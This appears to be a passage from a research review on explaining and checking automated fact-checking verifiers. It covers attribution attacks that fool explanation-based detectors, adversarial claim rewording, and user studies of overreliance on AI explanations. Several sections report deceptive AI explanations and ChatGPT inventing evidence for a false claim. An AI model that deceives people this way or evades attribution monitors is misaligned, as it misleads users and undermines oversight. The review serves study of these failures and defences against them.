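The study covered five verifiers and four datasets, but it computed LIME and SHAP scores for only three verifiers: RoBERTa, GFCE (a small model trained to label its own evidence as useful or not) and Llama-3.1-70B. On FEVEROUS with two labels, RoBERTa's Refuted verdicts depended mostly on relevant evidence, but its Supported verdicts mostly on the baseline. RoBERTa may have been answering Supported whenever it found nothing that refuted the claim. On AVeriTeC, the baseline dominated for every label with both RoBERTa and GFCE, and neither model was very accurate.

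On AVeriTeC, a single piece of evidence often pushed RoBERTa and GFCE towards the label Not Enough Info, although adding evidence should usually make that label less likely. Bussotti and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few claims with this label for the models to learn what it means.

Llama seemed to rely more on the evidence, but that result is less precise because the researchers used only 100 combinations of evidence per claim for Llama, compared with 500 for the smaller models.

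They also mixed irrelevant passages into the evidence to see which explanation methods could separate them from the useful ones. LIME and SHAP did better than GFCE's own explanations in 13 of 15 comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model that the researchers asked to list the useful evidence, was the most accurate on most of the datasets. But a model can pick out the right sentences and still base its verdict on something else. Bussotti and colleagues could not check whether Claude or GPT-4.1 Mini did this, because removing evidence in hundreds of combinations would have required too many paid queries.

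The study did not reword any claims or test whether attributions could separate right verdicts from wrong ones. Its results are more useful for finding a verifier's general tendencies than for deciding whether to trust one verdict. For instance, a developer who saw RoBERTa's large baseline for Supported would have a reason to add training examples whose evidence is missing or inconclusive.

### Same verdict, different attributions

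An alarm based on attributions also requires them to be stable when nothing is wrong. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* that they often are not. Their attack, TextExplanationFooler, replaces words with near-synonyms to change the attributions as much as possible without changing the model's answer. It requires access only to the model's outputs and attributions.

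They tested it on five datasets, six types of model and three attribution methods, and measured the correlation between the attributions before and after the edits. A correlation of 1 means the pattern of scores is the same, and 0 means the two patterns are unrelated. For one news item about a military base in Romania, the correlation fell to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the right topic fell only from 0.99 to 0.97.

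That example is less convincing than it looks, because one of the edits replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton". The text was still about world news but no longer reported the same event, so some change in the attributions was reasonable.

A later attack, TransformerExplanationAttack, makes more natural edits by having a language model suggest words that fit the context. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022), changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" lowered the correlation to −0.05. The sentences mean the same thing, and the model gave the same answer both times with at least 0.95 confidence.

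The paper argues that such cases violate the basic assumption that faithful explanations should be similar for similar inputs with the same output. But Yang and colleagues point out that unstable attributions may reflect an unstable model rather than a flawed attribution method. If the model relied on different words in the two sentences, both explanations could be faithful. Either way, a detector that treats unusual attributions as a sign of attack could raise an alarm when the verdict is correct.

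An attacker would not need access to the system either. Edits designed for one model and attribution method also changed the attributions of other models and methods, though by less. Even a list of word replacements prepared in advance had some effect on models that the attacker never queried.

Neither attack was tested on a claim verifier. The closest dataset contained news articles labelled reliable or unreliable, with no evidence to compare them with. Both attacks also left the model's answer unchanged, whereas someone trying to evade a detector would need to change the verdict while keeping the attributions looking normal. The two papers show that attributions are easy to manipulate, but neither tested this harder task.

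### Justifications for wrong verdicts

A written justification might expose an error more directly, because another program can read it. *DECEIVE-AFC* reworded claims in ways that sharply lowered the accuracy of systems that search the web. It also compared the systems' justifications for the reworded claims with those for the original claims. In the table, a higher score means the two sets of justifications were more alike.

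| Measure | What it compares | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared words | 0.470 | 0.617 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared pairs of neighbouring words | 0.257 | 0.423 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest run of words shared in the same order, allowing gaps | 0.324 | 0.465 |
| MAUVE | The two sets of texts as a whole | 0.385 | 0.945 |
| SummaC | Agreement in meaning | −0.389 | −0.193 |

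Successful attacks moved the justifications further from the originals on every measure. The study concludes that attacks succeed by changing how the system uses evidence and reasons about it. The scores are weak evidence for this, because a justification for "false" will differ from one for "true" whatever caused the verdict to change. The study reports only averages, which do not show how well a threshold would separate successful attacks from failed ones.

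A fact-checking system could not use this comparison anyway, because it receives the reworded claim and never sees the original. It can examine only the new justification, and the study notes that these justifications still seemed relevant and coherent. That may be partly due to how the attacks were selected. A rewording counted as successful only if the justification was related to the claim, which excluded cases where the text would have revealed the error.

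Checking whether a justification matches the verdict can catch some errors, such as the contradictory verdict on the Labor Day claim. Pavlíček and colleagues report that the system that blocked that verdict also withheld at least two correct Refuted verdicts on AVeriTeC claims. Such a check also misses errors when the reasoning and the verdict agree but are both wrong.

*DECEIVE-AFC* recommends checking the earlier steps as well, including how the system interpreted the claim, what it searched for and whether its sources are credible. For example, if a claim about the Malaysian plover led to a search for "the species", the query would reveal the problem even if the justification read well. The study did not test this proposal.

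### Proofs that determine the verdict

Proof-based verifiers compute the verdict from the explanation, which avoids a gap between the two. In *ProoFVer*, a language model breaks the claim into short pieces, matches them with pieces of the evidence, and labels each match with a logical relation. A small fixed program then reads the relations in order and outputs Supported, Refuted or Not Enough Info. The proof is faithful by design because the verdict depends only on these relations and their order.

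The model uses six relations:

| Relation | Meaning | Piece of the claim | Piece of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Both mean the same | a person's name | another name for that person |
| Forward entailment | The evidence is more specific | "novel" | "The Trial" |
| Reverse entailment | The evidence is more general | "The Trial" | "novel" |
| Negation | Exactly one must be true | "is a short story" | "is not a short story" |
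| Alternation | Both cannot be true, but both can be false | "a short story" | "a novel" |
| Independence | None of the above | "novel" | "Rashomon" |

In the paper's main example, the claim calls a work a short story and the evidence calls it a novel. The rest of the claim matches the evidence, so the relations are equivalence, alternation and equivalence, and the program outputs Refuted. If the model had wrongly labelled "short story" and "novel" as equivalent, the proof would show which step had failed.

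The format also prevents some errors that written justifications allow. Because the model has to copy its pieces from the claim and the evidence, it cannot invent a quotation. It also has to work through the claim from first word to last, so it cannot silently skip a false detail at the end.

But the proof faithfully explains only the last stage. A neural network chooses the relations, and it may choose one because of a shortcut. The proof would show the bad choice but not the reason for it. A second program could look for bad choices by checking the relations against reference works such as WordNet and the Wikidata database, which the researchers used to create training proofs. This might catch confusion between a novel and a short story. It would be less useful for a vague phrase such as "approximately one and a half months", which no dictionary lists as an alternative to "30 days".

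*ProoFVer* scored 13.2 points higher than the next-best system on the symmetric test. Its researchers had also prepared training proofs from that dataset, which may account for part of the gain. In another test, irrelevant retrieved sentences changed *ProoFVer*'s verdict 5.7% of the time, compared with 9.4% for a competing system from 2021. Both tests measured the verdicts, so they don't show how often a program could use the proofs to find a wrong one. *QA-NatVer* (2023) extends the approach by using a series of questions and answers to choose each relation, and it needs fewer training examples.

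### Comparing verdicts across paraphrases

A system that lacks the original claim can still paraphrase the one it receives and compare the verdicts. *Simpler becomes Harder* (2024) discusses consistency, the idea that a model should not give contradictory answers to two sentences that mean the same thing. If the verdicts on several paraphrases differ, the program could ask a person to review the claim.

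But inconsistency is common even without an attack. *Simpler becomes Harder* cites a 2021 study by Elazar and colleagues in which language models filled in blanks in sentences with equivalent meanings. Depending on the model, 39% to 51% of the answers contradicted each other. Recent verifiers seem to be more consistent. In the October 2026 study of polished claims, 3% to 15% of verdicts changed, but even at that rate, a program that raised an alarm after every changed verdict would flag many ordinary claims.

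Some of these changes are not caused by wording, since a language model can give different answers to the same input. Pavlíček and colleagues looked for such changes by running their system twice on identical claims. A consistency check needs the same comparison, so that it counts only disagreements beyond those repetition alone would produce.

The paraphrases may also change the claim's meaning. *Simpler becomes Harder* avoided this problem by using simplified texts that people had written or checked. A system that checks thousands of claims automatically would have to rely on its paraphrasing model to preserve their meaning.

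Consistent verdicts can still be wrong. If an attacker has removed the detail that makes a claim false, paraphrasing will not restore it, and the verifier may misjudge every version. The paraphrasing test by Abdelnabi and Fritz showed that false evidence causes the same problem.

Asking several different models has a similar weakness. *JuryProbe* (2026) gives the example of a claim that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013. Three language models all accepted the claim when they had no reference text, and all rejected it when given a reference that dated the release to 12 July. A program that looked only for disagreement would have missed the error, because the models agreed both times. This case is an illustration, so it does not show how often such errors occur, but it suggests that access to good evidence can matter more than the number of models.

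No published study seems to measure how many adversarial claims a paraphrase check would catch in a claim verifier, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### How many alarms would be right?

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 10,000 claims, of which 1% are adversarial, and its detector catches 90% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary claims. It catches 90 of the 100 adversarial claims and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones:

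Share of alarms that are right = 90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are and on the false-alarm rate:

| Adversarial claims | Attacks caught | Ordinary claims flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 48% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 67% |

Published tests usually contain a far higher share of attacks than a real system would probably see. Half of the test images in *ML-LOO* were adversarial. In the data that Sabir and colleagues used for BERT, the share was about 9% for news topics and 35% for IMDB reviews. A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, will therefore be higher in these tests than in most practical uses.

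A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. For *ML-LOO* on CIFAR-100 with DenseNet, lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% cut detection from 66% to 7% of attacks. If 1% of the images were adversarial, the share of alarms that were correct would also fall, from 12% to 7%.

Detecting attacks is also only part of detecting failures. If the verifier in the example judges 90% of ordinary claims correctly, it gets the other 990 wrong. A detector trained to recognise attacks won't necessarily flag these errors, and some of the 90 attacks it catches will not have fooled the verifier.

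A 15% hit rate can still be useful for deciding what a person should check first. Someone who reviewed all 585 flagged claims would find 90 attacks, compared with about 6 in a random sample of the same size. The flags would be a poor basis for reversing verdicts automatically, because most flagged claims are ordinary ones, and the verifier had judged most of those correctly.

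## Do explanations help people notice a wrong verdict?

When a program flags a doubtful verdict, a person still has to decide whether the verdict is wrong. An explanation could expose the error or make it more convincing. Researchers call it overreliance when people accept a system's wrong answer. Average accuracy can hide overreliance, because a persuasive explanation also helps people when the system is right. The most informative experiments therefore report results separately for correct and incorrect verdicts.

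### Claims written to fool people

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested 80 crowdworkers on claims from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia to fool other people. Each crowdworker judged 20 claims, half of them true. The study split the crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and showed each group different information.

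ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, a 2023 model) wrote the explanations after reading ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Its verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows how often people judged a claim correctly when ChatGPT's verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
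| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two explanations, one for each side | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, since it was 74% with explanations and 73% with paragraphs. People also took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with paragraphs.

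Explanations did 8 points better than paragraphs when ChatGPT was right and 19 points worse when it was wrong. Given those margins, explanations are better overall only if the system is right more than 19 / (8 + 19), or about 70%, of the time.

Showing people ChatGPT's arguments both for and against a claim reduced overreliance, but made them less accurate when its single explanation would have been right. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but it invented evidence for third place when arguing for it, and some people believed that argument.

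Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised accuracy on ChatGPT's errors from 35% to 43%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only four or five wrong verdicts, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

People who caught an error from the explanation alone most often noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation then stated both facts.

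*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment, in which 1,192 people saw true and false statements with feedback from GPT-3, an older language model. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, but less so when the verdict did not follow from the explanation.

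One of the study's published examples has its labels reversed. The claim "The black box in a plane is black" is labelled true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labelled deceptive. Flight recorders are orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation was right. A single mislabelled item would not overturn the result, but it raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked the others.

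### Evidence without a verdict

If seeing the system's verdict makes people miss its errors, one remedy is to show them only the evidence it found. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested this on sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers. The study's assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score.

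The assistant was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. Jain and colleagues concentrated on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, because those were the only ones on which people did better than it did. The assistant was right about 60.5% of them. Ten groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its output, and the table compares three of these groups.

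| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row: (69.8 − 0.605 × 86) / 0.395 ≈ 45. The reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the assistant was right, but lowered their accuracy by about 16 points when it was wrong. Quotations alone raised accuracy by 8 points when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, the difference of 2.5 points was not statistically significant.

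The assistant can find the right evidence and still give a wrong verdict. If it misreads a relevant quotation, a person who sees only the quotation can still reach the correct answer.

People still relied too much on the assistant even though the interface warned them that it could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following its errors either.

With practice, people became more accurate without help, and by a later round quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. In that round, showing people everything, including the confidence score, lowered their accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

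### A reason attached to a wrong answer

In a study of a related task, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (March 2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened species. About 30% of the answers were wrong, because the researchers had told a model to produce plausible errors.

One group could read the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the last saw an explanation written by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from 2025.

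| Support | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Explanation | 25 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 41% |

The last column is an estimate, which assumes that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong:

Wrong answers caught = (overall accuracy − share accepted + 0.3) / 0.6

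The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw explanations caught far fewer errors. They also accepted about 98% of the correct answers, which raised their average.

The study's design probably made the explanations more misleading than they had to be. The researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, but participants read that "a different AI will check the answer". They therefore had reason to treat one-sided arguments as an independent check. In some explanations the model still objected to a wrong answer, and it might have done so more often if asked for its honest opinion.

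### Explanations beside the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, January 2026) seems to point the other way. In the study, 208 people saw verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, on eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a certainty percentage, and half the verdicts were wrong. One group got explanations of the verdict, another got explanations of why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Everyone could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

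| Group | Used a correct verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict explained | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Uncertainty explained | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the model's verdicts, whether right or wrong, so evidence-focused explanations caused no detectable increase in overreliance.

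This result does not establish that explanations are safe. The comparison group also had the evidence, so the study measures only what explanations add when people can already check the sources. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, and the four-point rise for verdict explanations could be noise or a small real effect. Explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence.

Participants in the study chose between using the verdict and doing more research. The study did not measure whether they could tell true claims from false ones, and someone who chose more research had not necessarily spotted an error. Warren and colleagues adopted this choice after early testers, asked for a true-or-false answer, concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI system.

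### Why the results differ

Researchers have not settled whether explanations help people notice a wrong verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis from November 2026, still describes earlier findings as conflicting. Much of the conflict comes from differences between studies in what people could see and had to decide.

Access to sources is the most obvious difference. People who saw only an explanation, as in one of Si and colleagues' groups and in the March 2026 study, had nothing to check it against. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers. But according to Warren and colleagues, participants in that study clicked on sources only 22% to 28% of the time, so just seeing a link may have helped partly by making people think harder.

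Access to the evidence isn't always enough for people to notice a wrong verdict. In Si and colleagues' study, the group given both the paragraphs and the explanation judged only 43% of claims correctly when ChatGPT was wrong. In the Google DeepMind study, people had quotations beside the reasoning and verdicts but still relied too much on the assistant.

The style of explanation may also matter. ChatGPT summarised the evidence in a short paragraph, while the explanations in *Show me the evidence* quoted passages and described how each one affected the verdict or the certainty. Some participants said this helped them spot errors in the system's logic. However, none of these experiments compared a summary with quotations while keeping everything else the same. The Google DeepMind assistant also cited its quotations in its reasoning, and participants still over-relied on it.

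Stated certainty probably helped in Warren and colleagues' experiment. People used 62.6% of the verdicts with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. Every group saw the certainty figure, including the one without explanations. Si and colleagues did not warn people when a verdict was uncertain.

A low confidence score does not always make people cautious, though. In the Google DeepMind study, people relied too much on a verdict shown with its confidence score, even though the scores on these sentences were low. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that people became more likely to believe false headlines when the AI fact-checker was unsure about them. They may have taken "unsure" to mean the headline could well be true. The fact-checker also lowered belief in true headlines that it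 wrongly called false.

An explanation is useful only if the reader can test it, so task difficulty matters. In the March 2026 study, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers, such as where a study took place. The harm appeared on answers that combined information from several parts of an article.

Explanations did better on questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people recovered from just under half (47.5%) of wrong AI answers when they saw a language model's explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the answer. LSAT questions mostly test reasoning about a short text, so a reader can check each step without looking anything up, whereas checking a claim about Neptune's moons requires outside facts.

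Differences between tasks may also explain why showing both sides has had mixed results. In the Google DeepMind study, people who saw two opposing arguments were right 64.9% of the time, no better than with no help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports gains on disputed COVID-19 claims, of 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs and 4.7% for sceptics who had first misjudged a claim. Those participants started with strong opinions, so an opposing argument may have included something they had not considered. Someone with no view about a baseball manager's record can only go by which argument sounds better.

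### What professionals want from a system

Most of these participants were crowdworkers, and journalists may be harder to mislead. In *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024) showed 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists eight news items, two of which had deliberately wrong AI ratings. AI support raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 73% to 82% but the journalists' only from 88% to 89%, and the journalists agreed with the wrong ratings less often. The evidence on journalists is thin, because the study split the 27 among three versions of the system and put the wrong ratings on items whose truth was fairly clear.

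Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what they need (*Show Me the Work*, 2025). Nine wanted to be able to verify a system's output for themselves, and nine stressed that others should be able to repeat the check. Interviewees asked which sources the system had consulted, what search terms it had used and why it had considered a source relevant. They also preferred primary sources, such as court documents and official data, to the news articles and Wikipedia pages that automated systems often use.

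Eight participants wanted the system to explain its uncertainty. One asked what the difference between confidence scores of 65 and 74 meant. Another said a bare percentage would make him more sceptical, but a reason, such as a warning that a report's author had often had papers retracted, would be very useful. Only three raised faithfulness.

These are preferences, and the interviews did not test whether such explanations would help professionals catch more errors. Preferences can be a poor guide to what helps, as in the March 2026 study, where participants gave explanations the highest average rating for usefulness but people who used them caught the fewest wrong answers.

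### Reworded claims remain untested

None of these experiments used claims that a machine had reworded to fool a verifier, and no published study seems to have done so. FoolMeTwice comes closest, but people wrote its claims to fool other people. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes a test of machine-written explanations on FEVER statements, but those statements weren't adversarially reworded either. The evidence on whether explanations help people notice adversarial failures is therefore indirect.

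Which explanation helps people notice a wrong verdict probably depends on which part of the system failed. If the retriever found the right passage and the verifier misread it, a person who sees the passage has a fair chance of noticing. The error is harder to notice when a vague claim leads the search to the wrong pages, because the person sees the wrong pages too. In Si and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT was right about 80.4% of claims when the retrieved paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence and 67.6% when they did not. People's accuracy also fell when evidence was missing. In such cases, showing the search terms, which fact-checkers asked for, might help more than showing the passages.

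Confidence scores could make matters worse, because an attacker who makes the verifier confidently wrong also puts a high score beside the wrong verdict.

DEFAME, one of the web-searching systems in the *DECEIVE-AFC* tests, judged 53.7% of the reworded claims correctly. If people responded to its errors as they did to ChatGPT's in Si and colleagues' study, those who read explanations would judge roughly 63% of the reworded claims correctly, and those who read retrieved paragraphs about 67%. This estimate assumes that rewording leaves the paragraphs as useful as before. If rewording also harmed the search, the advantage of reading the paragraphs would shrink or disappear.
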